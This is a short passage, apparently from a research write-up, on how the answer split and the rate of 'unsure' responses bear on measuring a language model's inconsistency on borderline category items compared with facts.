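Verdicts on bookends become slightly steadier because merging the answers has moved the split from 50–50 to 30–70, and a more uneven split produces fewer differences between runs. The model is no better at recognising bookends as borderline. Hampton and colleagues could adjust for the split because people who divide evenly as a group may each be quite consistent. For repeated independent runs of one model, the split determines the flip rate exactly, so the same adjustment would remove any difference between facts and categories. The chance of an "unsure" answer is more informative, and should be close to 100 per cent for facts that the model knows nothing about and well below that for borderline items.
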